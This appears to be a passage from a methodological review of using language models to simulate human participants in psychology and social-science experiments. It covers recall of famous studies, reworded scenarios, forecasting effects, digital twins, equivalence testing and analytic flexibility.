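| Anchoring: index from 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing: gap between wordings | 50 points | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points |
| Sunk cost: gap in continuing | 35 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal groups: refusals | no human figure | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% |

In the Asch experiment, five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer before the model's turn. When the prompt did not name the experiment, none of the three models conformed in more than 1% of trials. When the prompt named it, the Llama models stayed below 1%, but gpt-oss-120B's conformity rose from 0% to 83.3% on the textbook task of comparing lines, and from 0% to 39.2% when it compared strings of symbols instead.

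In the named, invented version, the model conformed at almost exactly the human rate of 37%, but it never conformed on the same task when the prompt left out the name. A researcher who ran only the named version would therefore have found a match that means little. The unnamed version is the fairer comparison, because Asch did not tell his participants that he was studying conformity.

In some answers, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct length but still chose the group's answer, so it had not simply misjudged the lines. But Bose describes such a statement as "a generated explanation, not a window onto mechanism".

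Naming an experiment may also act as an instruction. A model trained to follow instructions might treat the word "conformity" in the name as a request to conform, even if it had learned nothing about Asch. Giving the task the wrong name, such as calling it a study of anchoring, would help show whether the model follows the label or identifies the experiment. Bose's design allows this test, but the published results do not include it.

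With personas, one model, Llama 3.3 70B, showed clearer signs of recall. When given the agreeable persona and the experiment's name, it conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of invented ones. Recall of a specific experiment would produce that pattern. The rate for gpt-oss-120B fell much less, from 96.7% to 85.8%. However, the Llama models made more mistakes on the invented version's symbol task even without a group, so that version was harder for them. The persona also described someone who "values group harmony highly", which comes close to telling the model to conform.

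Anchoring followed a different pattern. The anchoring index is 0 if the suggested number has no effect on the estimate and 1 if the estimate shifts by as much as the suggested number does. gpt-oss-120B scored exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions in every version, and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities. Averaging the two kinds of question would give about 0.5, close to the human 0.49, even though the model did not resemble people on either kind.

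The zeros probably reflect recall of facts rather than of a psychology experiment. If a model has learned the answer to a question, an anchor gives it no reason to change that answer. On an invented quantity, the anchor is the only information in the prompt, so Bose notes that relying on it may be rational. People often know a quantity roughly but not exactly, so questions on which the model also had partial knowledge would make a better comparison, but the benchmark included none.

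The framing effect is the share of answers choosing the certain option under the "gain" wording minus the share under the "loss" wording. When the prompt did not name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the certain option under both wordings, so the effect was only 2 points. Naming the experiment raised the effect to 62 points on the textbook disease problem and 79 points on the invented one. A model repeating a memorised figure should show the larger effect on the textbook problem, so this result counts against that kind of recall. The model may still have learned the general rule that framing experiments produce a difference between gains and losses. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 62 and 79 points may be due to the particular stories.

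When the prompt named the experiment, the disagreeable persona reversed the framing effect, to −32 points on the textbook problem and −46 on the invented one. The one-sentence personality description therefore mattered more than whether the problem was familiar.

The model showed almost no sunk cost effect. The gap was zero in nine of the twelve versions and no more than 2 points in the other three. Having the name of a famous effect is evidently not always enough for a model to reproduce it. But the materials stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which may have made the choice too easy. The model might still be influenced by past spending in a less obvious case.

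The main result in the minimal-group task was how often the model refused to divide points between its own group and another. It refused in 10.0% to 23.8% of trials without a persona and in at most 4.4% with either persona. Naming the study increased refusals for the textbook groups, which prefer the painters Klee or Kandinsky, but decreased them for invented groups formed by a coin toss. One possible reason is that the name made the fictional task look more clearly like a harmless exercise.

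These refusals make the remaining answers hard to interpret. In the named versions with no persona or the agreeable one, the model's favouritism was 0.22 to 0.25 for the textbook groups and 0.13 to 0.15 for the invented ones, compared with about 0.35 for people. But each version lost a different share of its answers, and nobody knows how the model would have divided the points in those trials. Bose's software at first recorded the refusals as unreadable replies because it did not recognise their curly apostrophes. Researchers who discard unusable replies without reading them could make the same mistake.

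The two failed experiments also show that a model can fail to reproduce a human effect for reasons unrelated to recall. In a test of whether people return favours, the agreeable persona always complied with a request and the disagreeable one almost never did, whether or not anyone had done them a favour. In a false-consensus test, Bose asked the model to estimate how many others agreed with it, then compared those estimates with repeated answers from the same model. The answers were so uniform that the model appeared to underestimate agreement by 4 to 19 points, whereas people overestimate it.

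PsyAgentBench therefore gives good evidence that a prompt's wording can make some effects appear, but less evidence about why. Of its results, Llama's fall from 46.2% to 3.8% looks most like recall. The benchmark cannot show how models handle famous findings that failed to replicate, because it did not include any. The same design could test ego depletion or the phone-name study, where a model recalling the original study would give different results from one simulating people accurately.

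### Rewording moral scenarios

If an effect disappears in a model when the content changes, researchers need to know whether it would also disappear in people. Bose had no human answers to the invented versions. Another group of researchers reworded 30 moral scenarios and collected answers to the new versions from both people and models.

The scenarios came from a set of 464 on which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated with human ratings at 0.95. The researchers changed the scenarios' meaning by altering a few words, sometimes only one letter. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times. The researchers warned everyone that strange wording was not an error.

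| Change in the scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully, then rightfully, convicted prisoners | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame, then shave, him | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour, then an elderly mosquito | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
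| Setting traps to kill stray cats, then rats | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |
| Driving an hour, then a second, out of the way to collect a friend | 3.14 to 3.01 | 3.78 to 3.76 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings didn't reflect most of these changes in meaning, although it rated killing rats less harshly than killing cats. The next table compares all four models. Its last column shows the average absolute change in rating.

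| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not applicable | not applicable | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Centaur did no better than Llama, despite its extra training on human choices. Both changed their ratings more than the two OpenAI models did, but only a little over half as much as people did. In statistical tests, Centaur and Llama each also differed from people in how their ratings of the original items related to their ratings of the reworded ones.

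The near-perfect correlations on the original scenarios are less impressive than they look. People gave 16 of the scenarios average ratings of 2.4 or higher and the other 14 ratings of −1.9 or lower, so a model could reach a high correlation just by sorting good acts from bad ones. The reworded scenarios include many that people rated near zero, so predicting their ratings takes finer judgement. Noise in the human ratings does not explain the poor results, because with about 187 people per version the human ceiling is roughly 0.99.

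*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier preregistered study. Model and human averages were almost perfectly correlated, but the models' ratings differed from the human averages on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range. In the paper's own experiment, people and models judged the motives behind an act of disclosure. The models reproduced some of the overall results, but in four of the five models, ratings of competitive motives were less closely related to judgements of character than in people. Comparing such relationships may help detect recall, because published summaries are more likely to mention an experiment's main result than its secondary patterns.

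The rewording study argues that models generalise to similar wording rather than similar meaning, and that psychologists should not use them as participants. Its data support the first claim for the scenarios and models it tested, but not for every model or experiment. It deliberately used changes that are easy to overlook, and all four models are now old. The results also do not prove that the models had memorised the original ratings. A model that had never read a scenario about cutting off an elder's beard might still treat the act as an insult, because text usually presents such acts that way.

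Perez-Cruz and Shin give a simpler example of dependence on wording in *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*. A model solved a logic puzzle perfectly in the form found on the internet but did poorly when they changed incidental details, even though the same reasoning should work for both versions. Small changes to a psychology experiment can alter people's answers too, so a similar drop there is evidence of recall only if people respond the same way to both versions.

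### Asking the model or using its training cut-off

The easiest check is to ask the model whether it recognises a study, as Yeykelis and colleagues did with Claude. A model that can give a paper's results was probably trained on them, but one that cannot may still have learned them from a review or news article. A model can also claim to recognise a study that does not exist. Even when it does know a study, its answer does not show whether that knowledge affected its behaviour as a simulated participant.

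A stronger safeguard is to use only studies whose results nobody knew until after the model's *training cut-off*, the date at which its training text ends. This depends on when the results became available, rather than on the model's answers about what it has learned. It also works for commercial models whose developers do not publish their training data.

A model may have seen a result even if the study was published after the model's training cut-off. The result may have appeared in a preprint or conference talk long before journal publication, or developers may have trained the model further on newer text. Researchers also have to turn off web search, or the model could look up the result. Each new model needs newer studies, so a benchmark based on cut-off dates becomes outdated.

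Supporters of simulation reply that models remain accurate when recall is impossible. GPT-3's training text ended before the 2020 election, yet it simulated votes in that election at least as well as votes in the two earlier ones. The models Bang and colleagues tested did no worse overall on polls conducted after their training than on older surveys. Models have also predicted results of experiments that were unpublished when the models' training ended.

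This is good evidence that recall of particular results does not explain all of the models' success. It is weaker evidence about experiments in general, since party loyalty changes little between elections and a model can predict many new votes from old ones. Comparing old and new studies can also hide leakage, because the newer studies may cover easier topics or have more reliable results. A model could then score equally well on both even if leakage had inflated its score on the older ones. Rewording the studies avoids this problem.

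A model can learn psychologists' mistakes from papers published before its training cut-off date. If many of those papers report that incidental cues change behaviour, the model may predict such an effect in a priming experiment that nobody has run. It would then be repeating an error from the published literature, even though it could not be recalling that experiment. Researchers could discover the error only by running the experiment on people.

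## Tests on preregistered and newly run human experiments

Researchers can avoid many of the errors in the published record by testing models against better human data. They can use preregistered experiments, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data and so have less freedom to pick out significant results afterwards. They can also run a new experiment on both people and models and judge the models' answers against the people's. Estimates of how well models do vary widely across these tests, largely because the tests measure different things.

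### Predicting the effects in 70 survey experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and two colleagues assembled 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The version they published in *Nature* in July 2026 covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, an average of about 1,700 per experiment. They prompted GPT-4 with descriptions of people and the text and questions from each condition, and asked it how those people would respond. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions.

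The predictions correlated strongly with the human effects. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used a slightly different set of 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The *Nature* version also reported high correlations for studies whose results were not public by the training cut-off, so recall alone cannot explain the model's success.

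GPT-4 was about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts. In a commentary on the study, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes that combining the model's predictions with human ones worked better than using either alone. This suggests that people and the model make partly different mistakes. The model was also somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

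Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A *megastudy* is a large experiment that tests many interventions on the same outcome. The likely reason for the drop is that a correlation across separate experiments can be high if a model predicts which experiments have large effects, even if it doesn't predict which treatment works best within each one. Suppose two treatments have effects of 0.00 and 0.05 in one experiment, and two others have effects of 0.30 and 0.35 in a second. A model that predicts 0.05 and 0.00, then 0.35 and 0.30, picks the wrong treatment both times, but its predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects. A health agency choosing between ten vaccination messages needs accurate predictions of which message works best, and this correlation does not measure that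 accuracy.

### Why a high correlation can hide effects of the wrong size

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation ignores errors of scale, but the squared error does not. If the true effect is τ and the model always predicts kτ, then

squared error = (kτ − τ)² = (k − 1)²τ²

When k is 2, a model that ranked every effect perfectly but doubled its size would have a squared error of τ², the same as the error from predicting no effect at all.

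Researchers could correct a constant twofold exaggeration by halving every prediction. With a correlation of 0.85, the rescaled predictions would account for 72% of the variation in the human effects (0.85²), which is very good by the standards of social science. But the same correction wouldn't work for every model. In Hoq and Weninger's experiment on political headlines, Llama greatly exaggerated the effect of the credibility label, while GPT-5.2 did not.

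Hoq and Weninger also measured how much the label changed the average rating in each of 63 combinations of headline, political group and label. The models' changes correlated with the human changes at 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.85 for Gemma and 0.72 for Llama. Llama therefore predicted fairly well where the label would matter most, even though it greatly exaggerated the label's overall effect. Part of the exaggeration may come from the temperature setting of 0, since less varied answers can make an effect look larger.

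A researcher needs human results from similar experiments to correct a model's effect sizes, and has to redo the correction after changing the model or prompt.

### Forecasting results from a study's plan

In Vivalt's test, the models read a study's registration or analysis plan and forecast its effect directly, as an expert might, rather than answering as participants. As with forecasts of replicability, accuracy on this task is no evidence that a model can simulate participants.

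The test covered 1,459 questions from 36 economics papers whose results first became public in 2026. Each model forecast only results released after its own training cut-off and had no web access. When Vivalt asked the models to report any results they recalled, they reported none from the papers in the test, but they did recognise results from some papers she had excluded because of earlier disclosures.

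GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, and the average absolute error was 0.098. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

To allow for sampling error in the reported effects, Vivalt subtracts the squared standard error (SE) from each squared miss:

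adjusted error = average of [(forecast − reported effect)² − SE²]

Suppose a model forecasts an effect of 0.10 for a study that reports 0.25 with a standard error of 0.12. The squared error is 0.0225, and subtracting the squared standard error, 0.0144, leaves 0.0081. In a second study, the forecast is 0.05, the reported effect is 0.10 and the standard error is 0.06. The squared error is 0.0025, and subtracting 0.0036 leaves −0.0011. A real squared error can't be negative, so the adjusted figure means little for a single study. Averaged over the two studies, the adjustment lowers the squared error from 0.0125 to 0.0035.

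The subtraction works because a forecast made before the results exist cannot be related to their sampling error. It would fail for a model that had learned the published results, since its forecasts could contain the papers' errors.

The next table applies the adjustment to the 538 questions since May for which standard errors were available. Lower figures are better.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting sampling error |
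|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.041 | 0.032 |
| Always zero | 0.047 | 0.038 |

The adjustment subtracts about 0.009 from every row because the same noise affects all the forecasts. It doesn't change the ranking, but it changes how useful the forecasts appear. GPT-6 Astra's error is 50% smaller than that of always predicting zero before the adjustment, and 62% smaller after it. GPT-5.1 was clearly the weakest model, and the other five had similar errors.

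These forecasts were also much better scaled than GPT-4's simulated effects. A line fitted to GPT-6 Astra's forecasts and the reported effects had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal. The models also gave a range for each effect that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges contained the result 75% to 83% of the time for five of the six models, and 65% of the time for GPT-5.1. Because the two tests used different models and different kinds of experiment, they do not establish that asking a model for an effect works better than simulating participants. Testing that would require running both methods on the same studies.

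The results may also overstate how accurately the models would forecast a typical study. Vivalt drew 14,103 questions from the plans but could match only a minority of them to a result in the eventual paper. She also chose studies with detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plan was longer. However, every model still beat the average-effect benchmark after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those forecast most accurately, so a few unusually easy papers do not explain the success.

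The consistency of a model's forecasts is little evidence of their accuracy. When Vivalt repeated her requests, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by an average of 0.011 standard deviations, about a ninth of the average difference between its forecasts and the human results.

### Comparing people with their own simulations

The most direct test is to simulate particular people and compare each simulation with the person it represents. Such a simulation, often called a *digital twin*, uses a prompt that contains far more information about one real person than an ordinary persona does.

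*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, which took each person almost two and a half hours in total. The 500 questions covered personality, reasoning, economic preferences and 16 classic experiments on judgement. The fourth wave repeated the experiments and a set of purchase decisions, so the researchers could measure how consistently people answered. They then gave GPT-4.1-mini each person's other answers and asked it to predict the repeated ones.

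For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer speak with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants also completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality test, five economic games with real money and five published experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares prompts containing demographics, a short self-description, survey answers, the interview, or the survey answers and interview together.

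On the General Social Survey, Claude matched 60.4% of people's answers when it had only their demographics, and 69.4% when it had their interviews. Survey answers worked about as well as interviews (69.3%), and using both raised the figure to 72.8%. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time.

Some of the improvement came from finding answers in the interview transcripts rather than predicting them. Joon Sung Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and evidence for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Using an interview this way is legitimate, but it would help less on a topic the interview didn't cover.

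### What dividing by self-consistency corrects and hides

Both teams compare the model's accuracy with people's consistency. Toubia and colleagues' twins scored 71.7% on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses, and people who answered the questions a second time scored 81.7%. Dividing 71.7 by 81.7 gives 88%, which allows for answers that people would change anyway.

The adjusted figure overstates how closely the twins match people, because random answers to the same questions scored 59.2%, or 72% after dividing by people's consistency. The twins' score was 56% of the way from the random score to people's own consistency.

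Park and colleagues' results allow a stricter comparison, against a rule that assigns everyone the sample's most common answer. In the last column below, 0% is that rule's score and 100% is people's own consistency.

| Source of predictions | Answers matched | Divided by self-consistency | Progress beyond the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% | below zero |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
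| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Survey and interview | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Demographic prompts scored 76%, which is barely better than ignoring individual differences. But the interviews and surveys gave the model a lot of real information about individuals, and this remains clear on the stricter scale.

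Dividing by consistency can also overstate a model's accuracy on questions that people answer inconsistently. If 60% of people repeat their answer to a question and the model matches 57% of answers, its adjusted score is 95%. If 95% of people repeat their answer to another question and the model matches 76%, its adjusted score is only 80%. The higher score could mean little more than that both the people and the model were close to guessing.

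A longer gap between waves would also raise the model's adjusted score, because more people would change their answers and the consistency figure would fall. In Park and colleagues' study, two-week consistency was higher than earlier reliability estimates from interviews years apart for 108 of 131 shared questions. Their benchmark was therefore stricter than one based on those estimates.

For researchers who run experiments, the bigger problem is that a model can predict individuals accurately and still get the treatment effect wrong. If a treatment raises every rating by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and the treatment and control groups are the same size, a model that ignores the treatment but is otherwise perfect will have an accuracy of 97.5% even though it predicts no effect.

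### Classic effects in the people and their twins

This happened in Toubia and colleagues' study. The human participants showed the published effect in 10 of 11 experiments that compared separate groups. The twins fully reproduced six of those 10, including framing and the calculator-and-jacket discount problem. In the anchoring experiment, the twins showed the effect for the height of a redwood tree but not for the number of African countries in the United Nations, because 98.8% of them gave the correct answer of 54.

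The twins did not reproduce the other three effects. People judged a doctor's decision to operate more favourably if the patient survived, whereas the twins, more sensibly, approved of it either way. In a test of how people choose between lotteries, every twin chose the safer option, so their answers did not vary enough to show the effect. The sunk cost effect ran in the opposite direction in the twins. In another experiment, about 45% of people and 4% of twins refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but protected against a flu with a 10% risk.

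The only effect that the human participants did not show was neglect of *base rates*. In 1973, Kahneman and Tversky reported that people judging whether a man was an engineer ignored whether engineers made up 30% or 70% of the group he came from. Toubia and colleagues' participants took the percentage into account both times they answered. The twins did not show the published effect either. They would have been wrong if judged against the 1973 paper, but they matched the people they were simulating.

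Park and colleagues took their five experiments from the online studies that Holzmeister and colleagues had repeated. Simulated and human effects correlated at 0.92 with the combined prompts, but with only five effects, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. The median simulated effect was 8.2 times the human one with demographic prompts and still 4.9 times with the combined prompts, which gave the model richer information.

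One of the five experiments, on people's willingness to harm others they see as less than human, had almost no effect in the human sample (d = 0.04, p = .52). The simulated results depended on what the prompt contained.

| Information in the prompt | Effect | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| People's own answers (no model) | 0.04 | no |
| Demographics | 0.23 | yes |
| Short self-description | 0.16 | yes |
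| Survey answers | −0.16 | yes |
| Interview | not stated | no |
| Survey and interview | not stated | no |

If the groups were about equal in size, the human interval runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.16. The human data therefore count against the effects produced by demographics and by survey answers, while the effect from self-descriptions is at the edge of that interval. One such experiment is not enough to tell whether interviews generally stop a model from producing effects that people do not show. It does show that the choice of persona can create, remove or reverse an effect even when the model and the simulated people stay the same.

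### New questions for the same people

Toubia and colleagues' classic experiments were well known long before GPT-4.1-mini was trained. To test digital twins on less familiar material, Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) invited the same people back for 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. The topics included hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods. Some studies used established designs, and others were new. The twins, now running on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions as the people.

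The next table compares four sources of answers. Accuracy is 1 minus the average absolute error divided by the range of the answer scale. The correlation measures how well the predictions distinguish between people who answered the same question.

| Source of answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
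| Model with demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Model with answers to 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding hundreds of answers to the demographics made almost no difference to accuracy but did improve the correlation. To show how this can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A model given only demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model given a fuller description might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

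A correlation of 0.20 is low. By the formulas for combining human and model data, it would increase a sample's effective size by only about 4%. But the correlation is low partly because the 500 answers used to build each twin contain limited information about the new questions. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's answers to each new question. When it predicted the remaining people's answers from the same 500 answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins were given no one's answers to the new questions, yet did as well as a statistical model trained on about 180 people. That could be useful to a researcher who has no data on a question.

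People's self-consistency shows how predictable an answer would be to someone who knew the person perfectly, while the statistical model gives a rough idea of how well anyone could predict it from the information available. In Park and colleagues' study, a similar statistical model matched 72.6% of General Social Survey answers, almost the same as Claude with surveys and interviews, although the statistical model had learned from other participants' answers to those questions.

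The twins also differed consistently from people. Their answers varied less than human answers for 94% of the outcomes, and were closer to the answers of the model given no personal information than to the human answers. They tended to know the correct answer to factual questions and to view technology more favourably. On average, they missed the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues estimate is about as inaccurate as asking ten people.

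A *default effect* occurs when people stay with whichever option they will get if they do nothing. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known design but none in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect leakage. This is plausible, but the two designs differed in other ways, and the twins also did not show two other effects that are famous in marketing.

### Why the studies reach different verdicts

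GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 is compatible with the twins' correlation of 0.20. The first compares average effects across experiments, so errors about individuals can cancel out, which can't happen in the second because it compares individuals within a question.

Individual-level correlations can be computed across questions for each person or across people for each question. According to Peng and colleagues, the original version of Park's study used the first method, which gives much higher figures. If everyone rates honesty at 6 or 7 and theft at 1 or 2, a model that predicts 6.5 and 1.5 for everyone will have a perfect correlation across the two questions for each person. Its correlation across people will be undefined because its predictions are the same for everyone.

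The choice of questions may also explain why the two teams disagree about whether rich descriptions make a simulation resemble a particular person. Park and colleagues' survey prompts left out the answers that Claude had to predict, but included many others about similar attitudes. Peng and colleagues often asked about topics far from the information in the prompt. Given a person's surveys and interviews, Claude agreed with that person 73% of the time and with a version of itself that had no personal information 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues' twins matched the model without personal information more closely than they matched the person. Claude Opus 5.5 is also much newer than GPT-4.1, so we can't tell from these studies whether the difference comes from better models or easier questions.

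A newer model and richer descriptions did not improve predictions of choices that involved money. Park and colleagues' participants played games in which they could share money, trust another player or contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographics missed people's choices by 0.27 on average, and predictions from surveys and interviews missed by 0.29. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first by 0.21. The simulations tended more than people did to choose whatever would earn the most money, and the interviews did not change this.

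Behaviour is not always harder to predict than survey answers, since many of the effects in Vivalt's papers concern what people did. But the model only had to forecast averages for those effects. In Park and colleagues' games, it had to choose as a particular person would, and a detailed account of someone's life may reveal little about how that person divides money with a stranger.

Peng and colleagues tested whether experts could tell which simulated results to trust. The experts predicted people's behaviour reasonably well but did not anticipate where the simulations would go wrong. The study asked 68 experts, mostly academics and managers, to predict the average results of five of the study's experiments for both people and twins. In all five, the human effect fell within the 95% interval around the experts' predictions, but the twins' effect fell outside it in three.

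## What a benchmark of robust findings requires

To test whether a model behaves like people, a benchmark must include effects that people do not show as well as effects that they do. Its answer key has to come from human studies large enough to distinguish real effects from absent ones, and researchers have to decide how to run and score the model before they see its answers. The main existing benchmarks meet only some of these requirements.

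### Choosing the effects

Researchers should choose the effects from the human evidence alone, before running any model. Once they have seen a model's answers, they can easily find reasons to drop the studies it got wrong, such as dated materials or unclear wording. An effect belongs on the robust list if a large replication found it, preferably in many samples. It belongs on the failed list only if the replication rules out anything more than a trivial effect. The phone-name experiment belongs on the failed list because its interval ended at d = 0.09. The discount problem with the original $5 saving does not, because its replication was compatible with both no effect and a substantial one. Hullman and colleagues add that models are of limited value when the outcome is open to interpretation, as "helpfulness" is in studies of bystanders, so such studies also make poor test cases.

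A benchmark also needs *true nulls*, which are changes that nobody expects to affect people's responses and that have no effect in a large human sample. For example, two groups could read the same story with different page numbers. True nulls help explain why a model shows an effect that failed to replicate. If it shows failed effects but responds to none of the true nulls, it may have learned psychologists' mistaken claims. If it also responds to the true nulls, it probably reacts to almost any change in the prompt. Old null results are a poor substitute because many came from studies too small to detect a real effect.

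Each effect that failed to replicate should resemble one of the robust effects in fame, age and originally reported size. If the robust effects are famous and the failed ones obscure, a model that recalls famous studies will have a high hit rate and a low false reproduction rate even if it doesn't simulate people. Recalling the original papers will raise both rates if the two kinds of effect are equally famous.

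A model could still recall the replications, so the benchmark also needs versions with new wording. Researchers have to test these versions on people too, because new content can change the effect in people. They should leave the experiment's name out of the prompt, since naming it can be enough to produce the effect. The strongest safeguard is to add new experiments whose results nobody knew before the model's training ended.

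### Comparing the size of effects

The target for each effect size should come from the replications, since the original estimates are often inflated. Replications in many places also show how much the effect varies between human samples. Suppose the average effect is d = 0.60 and the true effects in different samples have a standard deviation of 0.15. About 95% of samples would have true effects between 0.31 and 0.89. A model simulating the pooled sample should show an effect close to 0.60, but one simulating students at a single university could show 0.85 and still be accurate.

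An *equivalence test* checks whether a model's effect is close enough to the human one. Researchers set a range in advance, such as ±0.20 standard deviations, and the model passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects lies entirely inside it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, point out that a model can pass by not responding at all. If the human effect is b, its standard error is SE and the range is ±δ, a model that always predicts zero passes whenever

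|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ

Researchers can check this before running a model. In *Many Labs 2*, calling people "consumers" lowered trust by d = 0.12. With about 7,000 participants, the standard error would be about 0.024, so the left side of the formula is 0.16. A model that ignored the wording completely would therefore pass with a range of ±0.20 but fail with ±0.10.

The range can also be too narrow for any model to pass. When the human and simulated samples are independent, δ must exceed 1.645 × SE, which is 0.04 in this example. For a human study with two equal groups, a range of ±0.10 requires more than about 540 people per group, and ±0.20 requires about 136.

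Shao and colleagues applied this check to GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments that Ashokkumar, Hewitt and their colleagues had collected. At ±0.20, GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 effects that the original researchers had hypothesised. A model with no real response but as much random error as GPT-4 would be expected to pass on about 61, so the total is not evidence that GPT-4 predicted anything. A model that always predicted zero would have passed on 42 of the 58. The other 16 passes are the evidence that GPT-4 predicted something, because random error alone would be expected to produce only 1.6 passes on effects where a prediction of zero fails.

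Shao and colleagues' own test shows how a poor choice of outcome can hide a large error. In a human experiment with 4,003 Americans, one group, unlike the control group, was told that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message hardly changed people's intentions to speak up about the issue (0.007 standard deviations). Qwen and Gemma shifted slightly in the opposite direction, but both passed with a margin of ±0.10. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed. However, the message raised people's estimates of how much others cared by 0.351 standard deviations, while it raised Claude's by only 0.065.

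For a robust effect, the range of passing predictions should clearly exclude zero. For a failed effect, zero is close to the right answer, so a model that shows no effect should pass. Including both kinds of effect catches models that never show an effect as well as models that always do.

Researchers also need to check that the model's baseline leaves room for an effect as large as the human one. In a group experiment that Shao and colleagues simulated, an AI facilitator led people to mention 2.9 more of 30 relevant facts. Groups simulated with Claude already mentioned 27.24 facts without a facilitator, so they could gain at most 2.76 and could not have matched the human effect.

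### Fixing the settings in advance

*Analytic flexibility* is the freedom to choose among several reasonable ways of running or analysing a study. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much this freedom affects simulated samples. The human data came from 85 people who completed two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins tested 252 configurations, which varied the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information and the way the prompt presented the questions.

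Among the human participants, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. Across the configurations that gave usable results, the simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With 85 simulated participants, chance would produce a range of only about −0.1 to 0.5, so the settings affected the correlation. The result closest to the human figure, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00.

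Cummins then repeated Argyle and colleagues' third study, which compared the associations between survey answers in people and in GPT-3. The new test used 500 of the original respondents and 66 configurations, 53 of which gave enough usable answers. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The original GPT-3 data gave 0.72. A researcher could therefore report a clear success or a clear failure from the same human data, depending on which configuration they used.

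Copying settings that worked elsewhere is unreliable. GPT-3.5 with a temperature of 1.5 and full background information performed best in the second test, but the same settings ranked at only the 27th percentile in the first test for recovering the correlation between the questionnaires.

Cummins recommends choosing the settings on one part of the human data and testing them on another. This worked fairly well in the larger data set, where the best configuration's correlation with the human pattern fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. It failed in the smaller one, where the chosen configuration matched the human correlation almost exactly in the first half of the sample but gave −0.02 in the second half, compared with a human value of 0.36. The human correlation was too noisy a target, typically differing by 0.24 between two random halves.

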